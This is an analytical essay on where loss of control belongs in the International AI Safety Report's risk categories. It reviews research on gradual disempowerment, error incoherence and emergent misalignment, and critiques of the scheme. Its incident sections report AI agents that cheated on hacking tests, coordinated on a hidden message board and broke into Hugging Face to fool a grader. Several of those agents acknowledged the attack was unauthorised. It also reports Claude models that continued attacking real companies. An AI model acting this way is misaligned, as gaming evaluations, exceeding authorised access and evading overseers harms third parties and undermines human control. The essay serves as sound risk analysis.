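Deliberate loss of control stayed in the section on loss of control, so the criminal's agent is still listed under malfunctions, although it fits malicious use better. Bengio and colleagues also add a motive there that connects deliberate loss of control with the section on autonomy. As people become more attached to AI systems, some may try to remove the restrictions on them for ethical reasons.

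### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed theory of passive loss of control in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which came out in the same month as the 2025 edition. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that these institutions serve people fairly well now, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people's work, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people's work.

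In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. People do most of the work, and how they spend their wages determines most of what the economy produces. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what those people wanted.

The argument about governments is similar. States funded by oil rather than by taxes on their citizens tend to be less responsive to those citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might also become less responsive. It would also need fewer human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

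One objection is that people would notice and use one institution to correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and share the money among its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make citizens dependent on the government just as the government stopped depending on them. The companies could also use their growing wealth to lobby against the tax. And people might find it hard to recognise the change as a problem, since they could grow richer while their share of influence shrank.

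The most important claim for the report's categories is that all this could happen while each AI system successfully pursued the goals people had given it. No system would have malfunctioned, and nobody would need to have used one maliciously. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, and their subtitle calls the risk "systemic". They also call a society that stops serving people "misaligned", so one could say that the society had malfunctioned, although the report's glossary applies "misaligned" only to AI systems.

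The theory rests on economic reasoning and historical comparisons, and nobody has observed the whole process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. But the process might undermine itself. If mass unemployment led to unrest that stopped companies from building data centres, people might still have enough influence to reverse the process.

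Parts of the theory overlap with the 2026 edition's sections on systemic risks. The labour markets section covers the possible shift of income from workers to the owners of capital, and the autonomy section covers skills, beliefs and companionship. Neither discusses what happens to a government that no longer needs its citizens or, apart from the brief remark about accumulation, how losses in one area might cause losses in another. Two of the theory's originators, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, joined the writing group for that edition, but this doesn't show what they thought of how it classified risks.

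### Decisive and accumulative risk

The caption to the 2025 diagram mentions a related distinction between sudden "decisive" scenarios and gradual "accumulative" ones. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines decisive risk as the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent system that takes over the world's resources to pursue a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

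Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Small errors in AI systems grow into failures in hospitals and communication networks, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

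This story includes risks from all three of the report's categories. The propaganda and the cyberattack are malicious use, the failures in hospitals are malfunctions, and the job losses are a systemic risk. None of them alone would have caused the collapse, so someone who studied each category separately could miss the danger. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem," in which some risks can build up unnoticed between the separate frameworks that researchers and regulators use.

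The story is less clearly about loss of control, because society collapses without any AI system having to escape anyone's control, and the attackers may fully control the software they use. The distinction between active and passive loss of control therefore doesn't match the one between decisive and accumulative catastrophes, which is about how a catastrophe develops rather than how people lose control of AI. For example, a misaligned agent that damaged one company's records might be an active loss of control but only a minor contribution to an accumulative catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment is different again, because it doesn't require a collapse and could happen during an economic boom.

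Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since most economies did recover. The accumulative hypothesis is more convincing as a warning about how risks combine than as a forecast of permanent collapse.

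### Competitive pressure

Both active and passive loss of control become more likely when companies or countries compete. Competition discourages work on safety. As the 2025 edition observes, it can also make them delegate more to AI than they would otherwise choose, which can lead to passive loss of control.

Kulveit and colleagues explain how competition might push companies to hand decisions to AI. A company that insists on human oversight decides more slowly and pays more for labour than a rival that doesn't. Investors prefer the rival, partly because it can copy an AI system but not an experienced employee. Companies and workers who expect automation also invest less in training, so fewer people can do the work, which strengthens the case for automating it. In the lending example, a bank might lose its customers long before anyone could show that keeping its loan officers had been wise.

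Governments also face competitive pressure from one another. A law requiring human oversight would reduce the pressure on banks, but Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to work poorly unless many countries adopt them. A country that gave up some of AI's economic benefits would lose influence to those that didn't, so the researchers regard the limits mostly as a stopgap.

Competition could even encourage deliberate loss of control, as when the trading firm's owner makes his agent unstoppable because he fears his rivals. But competition also makes companies release unreliable chatbots, which are ordinary malfunctions, so a shared cause is not a reason to put a risk in several categories. The role of competition is a better reason to discuss it separately, as the interim edition did under cross-cutting risk factors.

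### One section or several

The obvious reply to this case is that any short list of categories will have overlaps. Privacy also fits all three, but the 2025 edition discussed it in one place. If the report split up every risk that could arise in more than one way, readers would have to look in several sections to learn about each one.

This reply works well for the two active kinds. The criminal's agent and the software company's agent would need many of the same capabilities, such as evading oversight and copying themselves. Engineers who found an agent spreading across their servers might not know for days whether someone had told it to, and they would have to contain it either way. Two separate discussions would repeat most of the evidence.

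It works less well for passive loss of control, which doesn't require a system to deceive anyone or resist shutdown. The remedies also differ. Better monitoring of an AI model's reasoning would not bring back a bank's loan officers. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation in important sectors. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central, international oversight modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and for accumulative risks, a network of bodies that watch different sectors. So there is a good case for moving passive loss of control to the systemic risks, as the 2026 edition partly did, and for keeping both active kinds together.

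A cross-reference in the section on human autonomy would solve part of the remaining problem. The 2026 footnote refers readers from loss of control to that section, but the section has no reference back and no note that it contains part of an older discussion of loss of control. One sentence could add both. The report would still lack material on institutions that depend on AI they can't supervise, which would need its own section or a longer section on autonomy.

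Adding a second axis would be a bigger change. The three categories mostly describe how harm arises, whereas loss of control describes what happens as a result. The report could classify each risk by both cause and outcome, as in this invented grid.

| How the harm arises | People keep control of the AI | People lose control of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | A fraudster clones a voice | A criminal's agent ignores every order to stop |
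| Malfunction | A chatbot invents a legal citation | A misaligned agent escapes its developers |
| Systemic risk | Translators lose work to chatbots | Banks can't lend without AI that they can't supervise |

The grid shows at a glance that loss of control can arise in all three ways, without forcing anyone to choose a single cause. It could also help an official see which cases a proposed law would miss. For example, a law against misusing AI might deter the criminal but would do nothing about the banks.

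*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes this approach much further by describing each risk along several dimensions. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and involving many AI agents. It lists three other dimensions, including the order of the risk and the entity behind it, as "variable". Extra dimensions help little when a risk can take almost any value on them.

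A second axis would not fix the first one either. The trading firm's agent belongs in the right-hand column of the grid, but it still doesn't fit any of the rows. The writers would also have to decide where in a printed report to discuss each cell. If they gave loss of control one section, they would again have to choose a heading for it, and if they gave it three, they would have to explain the same capabilities more than once.

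## Whether recent AI behaviour looks like malfunction

In everyday English, "malfunction" usually suggests erratic behaviour. How well the heading "malfunctions" suits loss of control therefore depends partly on whether advanced AI systems in practice fail erratically or skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

### Consistent and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this. Four of the five researchers worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, or belonged to its fellowship programme. They gave AI models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

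Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0%, where the model makes the same error every time, to 100%, where its errors have no consistent direction.

For an invented example, suppose four AI systems each try four times to heat a room to 20°C.

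| System | Results (°C) | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| Erratic | 16, 24, 16, 24 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Older | 23, 23, 25, 25 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| Newer | 20, 20, 22, 22 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The steady system behaves as though its goal were 24°C, while the erratic one behaves like a broken thermostat. The newer system is much better than the older one and no more erratic, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias has fallen. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't always mean a system has become less predictable.

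Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk. They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer, and for the repairs, they recorded which automated tests the code passed.

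Across these tasks, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its error. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each science question and each software repair into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts succeeded about as often, but their errors were substantially more random. In one case, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected, a subject very important to loss of control.

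The effect of model size was less clear. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share of error stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As model size increased, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (random error), which suggests that the models learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

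Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. If they are right, "malfunction" describes most serious failures well, even in its everyday sense. Active loss of control would also be somewhat less likely, since a system that had to evade people for months would need to act consistently throughout.

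They suggest that random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them. One way to correct them is to average several answers. When they did this with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. But an agent often can't average its actions in the real world, because some of them, such as deleting a database, may be impossible to undo.

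However, a consistent error doesn't necessarily mean that a model has the wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but it may have learned a false fact. The study measures how predictable failures are, which is only a rough guide to whether a system is pursuing a goal.

The study also provides little evidence about goal misspecification, because its tasks had clear right answers and the researchers did not think that training had rewarded the wrong thing. They divide bias into two parts: how far a model departs from what its training rewarded, and how far the reward departs from what its developers wanted. Greater capability should reduce variance and the first part of bias, but not the second. Hägele and colleagues therefore worry that the second part would come to dominate the error where developers reward the wrong thing. In that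 case they expect consistent misbehaviour, rather than the accidents they expect from well-trained systems.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training

Research on "emergent misalignment" examines one way training can go wrong. Researchers train a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, and it then behaves badly on unrelated questions. The effect may be less erratic than it sounds. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven, since some questions bring out much worse answers than others.

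Zhang and colleagues found some patterns in this unevenness. They could use the original model's internal activity when it read a question to predict how well aligned its answer would be after the narrow training. The training had also shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways for the training examples and the test questions. Finally, they varied the training schedule to look for a version of the model that learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

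These results suggest that one fault in training can change a model's behaviour in many situations, and in a partly predictable way. That is closer to bias than to variance, although Zhang and colleagues did not use the same measure as Hägele and colleagues. It is also quite different from pursuing a single wrong goal, since a chatbot could give harmful answers on a dozen subjects without a plan connecting them.

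Neither kind of study can show how often deployed systems cause serious harm. Researchers who study emergent misalignment choose the narrow training themselves, so they learn what such a fault can do but not how often companies introduce one by accident. Hägele and colleagues used ordinary commercial models, but tested them on questions and exercises where a failure harmed nobody.

### The breach of Hugging Face

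In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it.

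The test consisted of hacking exercises in which each agent had to exploit one particular weakness in a practice program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some exercises were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and these 198 made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another.

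Stuck agents found a way to leave messages in a shared service. About 1,200 of them used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

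By then the agents already knew how to work out their flags by cheating. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a grader would check how they had found the flags. Many attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how to fool this grader. When Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attackers, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work, and 21 in helping their peers. OpenAI's grader did not check how the flags were found, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

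Much of this looks like competent pursuit of the wrong goal. The agents spent days trying to pass the test by cheating, divided the work, and left notes so that others could continue when their own time ran out. Some gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the rest. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. On 11 July, when the attack was growing fastest, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined it, though a few refused because they thought it was wrong.

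Other parts went badly. The whole effort depended on a false belief about the grader, and many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. They confidently predicted when their computers would reset, and were wrong. OpenAI describes agents getting in each other's way, including one that blocked another's work and ignored requests to pause. The agents carried out many individual steps well but were poor at judging which steps were worth taking.

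In Hägele and colleagues' terms, the attack seems to have come more from bias than from variance, although they did not study it. The bias also seems to be the kind their tasks left out. OpenAI found that agents cheated in increasingly complex ways during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced the cheating.

However, the 700 agents read one another's messages and took instructions from one another, so they do not count as 700 separate attempts at a task. In one case, an agent hesitated because the action was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". A bad idea could therefore spread through the group and look like a tendency that every agent had from the start. Agents had also built a similar message board during training in May and June, and built another after OpenAI wiped the first, which is better evidence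 of consistency.

The agents' motives are also somewhat uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. But their account agrees with what people at Hugging Face concluded. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

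People at OpenAI made serious mistakes too. They ran this test without the safeguards used on the company's products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The current version of that system would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the breach.

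Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One internal team had seen an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, as early as late May. But the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these observations were.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

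After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

These tests were also hacking exercises. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment. The models were supposed to find and attack a target, so they treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

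The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four of its runs, it recognised that the system was real and carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model had reasoned early on that this would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, but later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. The third model, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

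Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around a model. It saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. This assessment is convincing for the research model, which stopped once it understood the situation. It is also convincing for most of what the other models did before they had reason to doubt what they had been told.

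Anthropic's explanation is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the model carried on because it assumed that the real company was part of the challenge, but its detailed account reports such reasoning in only two of the four runs. Anthropic also has an interest in blaming the test rather than the model. To its credit, it says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, and that it will train its models to do better.

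The bias and variance study measures erratic behaviour by comparing repeated attempts by the same model, so the different reactions of the three models do not show erratic behaviour in that sense. Opus 4.7 did the same thing in all four of its runs, but four runs are far too few to establish a pattern. Anthropic also warns against drawing conclusions from the differences between the models, because the comparison was not controlled.

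Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the rate at which Claude would attack real systems for ordinary users. The models had been told to hack something, and the tests left out safeguards that Anthropic says would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI's test also ran with reduced safeguards. Both incidents are much better evidence of what the models can do than of how often the companies' products would do it.

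### Which category each part falls under

Each incident combined human error, choices by AI systems, and harm to other organisations. Neither company sorts these parts into the International AI Safety Report's categories, so the following table is an analysis based on the report's definitions.

| Part | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's tests | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Impossible exercises, missing safeguards, neglected warnings | Open internet access, wrong information in the instructions | Malfunction, as a fault in engineering |
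| The systems' choices | Cheating, and an attack that many agents knew was outside their task | Attacks on real systems that the models took for simulations, and in some runs continued after recognising them as real | Malfunction |
| Harm | A break-in at Hugging Face, with loss of credentials and some private data | Break-ins at three organisations, with loss of credentials and access to data at some of them | Malfunction, because nobody intended it |

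The harm is the hardest part to classify, because the same data theft by a criminal would count as a cyberattack, which the report lists under malicious use. The people running these tests did tell the systems to hack, but they meant them to attack practice targets. That intent matters for deciding what went wrong, though it probably made little difference to the Hugging Face staff who had to secure their servers afterwards.

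The human errors fit the report's categories less well than the table suggests. The interim edition lists missing safety features among the ways AI products fail, which would cover the safeguards absent from OpenAI's test. A warning not reaching a manager is a risk management problem, which the report covers in a different chapter. No part of either incident is clearly systemic, since neither depended on widespread use of AI.

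An entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the unauthorised access to a "malfunction" of Anthropic's models "due to misconfiguration of test environments". This is weak support for the category, because an AI system generated the text and the OECD says it does not represent official views. The wording also combines two faults, since people misconfigured the environment and the models then chose what to attack.

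Shah and colleagues' test for telling misalignment from mistakes separates the systems' choices more clearly. A Claude model made a mistake when it attacked a real company because it had false information about where it was. Opus 4.7 came closer to misalignment when it continued after recognising that the company was real, unless it sincerely believed that Anthropic wanted it to attack a real company. That exception does not apply to many of OpenAI's agents, which acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised. The report's "malfunctions" heading covers all of these choices, but only the first is much like an ordinary error.

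### The judgement of February 2026

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "current systems lack the capabilities" to pose a risk of loss of control. They do not appear to have publicly revised this judgement since July. Strictly, the incidents don't contradict it, because neither was a loss of control as the report defines it. In both cases there was a clear way to regain control, and it wasn't extremely costly.

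People could still stop the systems once they knew what was happening. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert, and later quarantined the research model. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it first found signs of a problem. None of its models had copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape.

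But for much of July, OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing. They set up their second message board on 8 July, and the company did not connect their activity to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July. In the meantime, they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI could have halted the agents at any point, but for several days it wasn't effectively overseeing them, and the 2025 edition counts effective oversight as part of control. The October 2025 Key Update refers more loosely to AI companies "losing control" of systems, which would describe this fairly well if it were not limited to deployed systems.

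The incidents weaken the February judgement about capabilities, which rested on older evidence, such as agents losing track of long tasks. In July, agents kept a project going for days by sharing notes and handing over unfinished work. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. If so, testing agents one at a time could seriously underestimate what they can do together.

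OpenAI goes further than the February edition. It calls the breach a "warning shot" and says today's models are capable enough to make "loss-of-control incidents" possible. It doesn't define the phrase, which might include much less serious events than Bengio and colleagues had in mind.

It is also unclear whether the agents would have resisted a determined attempt to stop them. When Hugging Face cut off their access, at least one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. Others went on to attack OpenAI's systems. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in different circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

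## How journalists, officials and researchers read the placement

Few ministers will read a long scientific report. They are more likely to see a summary by their own officials, a law firm or a news outlet. Those summaries are therefore a good place to check whether the heading "malfunctions" makes loss of control sound like an ordinary fault.

### Ten summaries

Three of the ten summaries compared here never mention loss of control when they describe malfunctions. The Australian government's page on the 2026 edition gives one example for each category, and its example of a malfunction is misleading information. *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabitilies* by CADE, a civil-society project, equates malfunctions with technical failures, such as invented facts and incorrect code. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications,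 uses all three categories and cites the 2025 edition. It attributes malfunctions to technical failures, biased training data and people's poor understanding of what a system can do.

The other seven mention loss of control. IISD, a policy institute, mentions it and reliability in a single phrase. Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*, an article for compliance staff, lists it with reliability and bias but explains only reliability. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, has a subheading for each. Knott, in *A summary of what’s in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, slides for a university talk in New Zealand, also covers them separately. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, an article for security professionals, calls loss of control "hypothesized" and links it to misalignment.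 Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, both from the technology press, discuss it together with autonomous systems.

| Summary | Edition | How it describes malfunctions | Loss of control | Link to reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 2025 | Technical failures, biased data, misunderstood capabilities | Not mentioned | None |
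| Knott | 2025 | Unintentional harms arising from use | A hypothesised future risk | Separate slides |
| Global Relay | 2025 | No general description | Named but not explained | Same list |
| Australian government | 2026 | Misleading information, as an example | Not mentioned | None |
| CADE | 2026 | Technical failures | Not mentioned | None |
| IISD | 2026 | No general description | "Possible" | Same phrase |
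| Inside Privacy | 2026 | Systems fail or operate outside intended parameters | Own subheading | Separate subheadings |
| Security Management | 2026 | Failures of AI systems | "Hypothesized" | Another risk in the same category |
| Computer Weekly | 2026 | No general description | Included in the category | Through autonomous agents |
| heise online | 2026 | No general description | A risk that "still exists" | Through autonomy, in the same paragraph |

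These ten summaries are an illustrative sample, and ten others might give a different count. A summary can also omit a risk because it is short. The Australian page gives only one example of malicious use, cyberattacks, so it also leaves out biological weapons.

Length explains the other two omissions less well. CADE covers six of the eight risks that have their own sections in the 2026 edition, leaving out only loss of control and manipulation. ITU covers two of the three malfunctions in the 2025 edition. Both had room for loss of control but described malfunctions in terms that better fit ordinary faults.

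All ten summaries name the report's three categories. If loss of control had been a fourth, all ten would probably have named it too, even the shortest. The clearest practical effect of the placement is that a writer can describe the whole scheme accurately without mentioning loss of control.

The seven that mention loss of control contain little about how bad it could be. Knott repeats the 2025 edition's phrase about high potential severity, and Security Management notes that regaining control could be expensive or impossible. None of the seven mentions human extinction. The heading may not be the reason, though, because the 2026 executive summary's paragraph on loss of control doesn't describe the consequences either, and journalists often work from that summary.

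The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* is organised differently and gives loss of control more prominence. It discusses the risk in its sixth takeaway, on AI systems getting better at undermining oversight, and mentions the fear that powerful systems could harm people. One article proves little, since its writer may just have found the subject interesting, but it shows that a journalist who ignores the categories can give the same material a different emphasis.

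### Where the grouping caused confusion

None of the ten summaries explains why reliability and loss of control belong together. IISD refers to "malfunctions due to reliability challenges and possible loss of control", which makes loss of control a cause of malfunctions rather than an example of one. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, another article on the 2025 edition, describes malfunctions as ranging from hallucinations and bias to a potential loss of control. This wording, like that in the 2025 executive summary, suggests a scale with loss of control at the extreme end.

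Computer Weekly merges two separate problems. According to its article, autonomous agents make it harder for people to intervene and could also let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. The first problem is about reliability. Bengio and colleagues instead attribute the second to models increasingly recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in them. A reader of the article could conclude that dangerous capabilities go undetected because agents are hard to supervise, and miss the possibility that a model behaves differently during testing.

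The paragraph in heise online begins with faulty code and false information, moves on to autonomous systems, and ends by saying that the risk of loss of control still exists. A reader might easily think that today's systems already pose this risk, although Bengio and colleagues wrote that those systems lacked the capabilities. Grouping a hypothetical event with everyday faults under one heading may therefore exaggerate the risk, by making it seem as real as those faults, or play it down, by making it seem minor.

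The reader's profession probably matters too. Security Management gives separate headings to deepfakes, biological and chemical risks, and cyberattacks, and puts malfunctions and systemic risks under "Other Risks". Its readers protect organisations against attackers, so malicious use would have come first whatever the other categories were called.

Some industries use "loss of control" as a technical term. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in the car industry that a car has skidded off the driver's intended path. A transport official might find it natural to list loss of control as a malfunction, and might also underestimate what AI researchers mean by it.

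### Criticism of the scheme

Published criticism of the placement is rare. The closest example is a policy brief from Delft University of Technology, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), published a week after the 2025 edition. Dobbe lists the risks in all three categories, including loss of control, and objects that the report doesn't consider how complete the lists are or explain how the risks were chosen.

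In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues partly answered the first objection by warning that the categories were not exhaustive, but they still did not explain how they had chosen the risks. They list Dobbe as an informal reviewer of that edition, though nothing published shows whether he prompted the warning.

Dobbe's main argument comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and organisations. On this view, a model can't be safe or unsafe by itself, because the danger depends on where people use it and what they do when something goes wrong. He also distinguishes safety from reliability. For example, an agent that deletes files exactly as instructed is reliable, but it isn't safe if the company has no backups and lets anyone give it instructions.

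Dobbe states in a section title that foreseeable malfunctioning should not be framed as a cause of "unintended harms". This challenges the test that the 2025 edition uses to separate malfunctions from malicious use. Suppose a company knows that its training reward might teach an agent to disable monitoring software, and releases the agent anyway. The company doesn't want the harm that follows, but calling the harm unintended draws attention away from its decision. The same is true of a company that releases a chatbot knowing that it gives false medical advice. Dobbe's objection therefore applies to the whole malfunction category, and moving loss of control out of that category would not resolve it.

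Other researchers have used system safety to study loss of control directly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method that safety engineers developed for analysing accidents. In its case studies, AI is one component of a larger control system, but the paper argues that they point to features likely to contribute to a frontier system escaping everyone's control. If that is right, loss of control has something in common with ordinary engineering accidents. The case studies can't settle this, because none of them involves a system that works against the people in charge of it.

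Stix and colleagues describe a future "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause loss of control once a malfunction triggers it. The malfunction could be misalignment or something else, which they call a "pure" malfunction. They support the placement insofar as they treat misalignment as a kind of malfunction. But they treat malfunctions as causes and loss of control as a possible result, so listing loss of control as a malfunction would confuse the result with its cause.

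Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions could still occur after researchers solve alignment, so society would need permanent precautions, such as emergency plans and strict limits on what AI systems may do. A government that saw loss of control only as a misalignment problem might drop those precautions too early. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

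Stix and colleagues also grade events by severity and by how hard it is to stop the harm. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain and causes less damage than the threshold US agencies set for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 would probably be a deviation. The scale allows minor incidents and catastrophes to be discussed together, but they caution that its boundaries are not exact.

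Knott calls it "mostly right" to classify bias as a malfunction rather than as malicious use, then describes loss of control on the next slide without commenting on its category. He defines malfunctions as harms that arise unintentionally from use. That definition fits bias better than loss of control, because a system could escape control while its developer was still training or testing it, before it had any users.

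### The complaint about speculation

The opposite objection is that loss of control doesn't deserve a section at all. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a general form of this argument, without discussing the report's categories. It reviews the evidence from 2023 to 2025 and concludes that nobody had observed what existential-risk scenarios require, such as sustained self-improvement by AI systems or lethal misalignment that people can't correct. It argues that the idea of existential risk mainly distracts from surveillance by technology companies and the concentration of computing power. A critic with this view probably wouldn't care which heading loss of control came under.

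The paper describes current models as narrow tools without the properties that would make catastrophe plausible. That description has become harder to defend since AI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. But people regained control of those agents, and the incident is weak evidence on whether extinction is plausible.

Some contributors to the report have expressed milder concerns about emphasis. In Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Sayash Kapoor regrets a recent shift from evidence-based safety towards arguments based on speculation and existential risk. He also warns that governments could encourage companies to take more risks if they disown safety altogether. He was speaking about the wider debate rather than the placement, and he later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition.

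Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the 2026 edition, made a related point on a panel about its findings. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, she called for attention to systemic risks, including manipulation, loss of autonomy and anxiety about jobs, because together they could threaten democracy. She grouped manipulation with systemic risks to show how harms combine, although the 2026 edition lists it mainly under malicious use.

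None of these critics argues that the label "malfunctions" makes loss of control sound too minor. Researchers who take the risk seriously have mostly proposed their own schemes, which separate misalignment or loss of control from accidents.

### Documents that use the scheme or depart from it

ITU's report is the clearest case of borrowing. It takes the three categories from the 2025 edition, which it cites, but leaves out loss of control.

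*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from July 2026, does the reverse. Casper and Mindermann (2026) wrote it with several coordinators and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They present it as a complement to the International AI Safety Report and use the report's definition of general-purpose AI, but they organise it by research area: risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. The assessment of loss-of-control risk has its own section.

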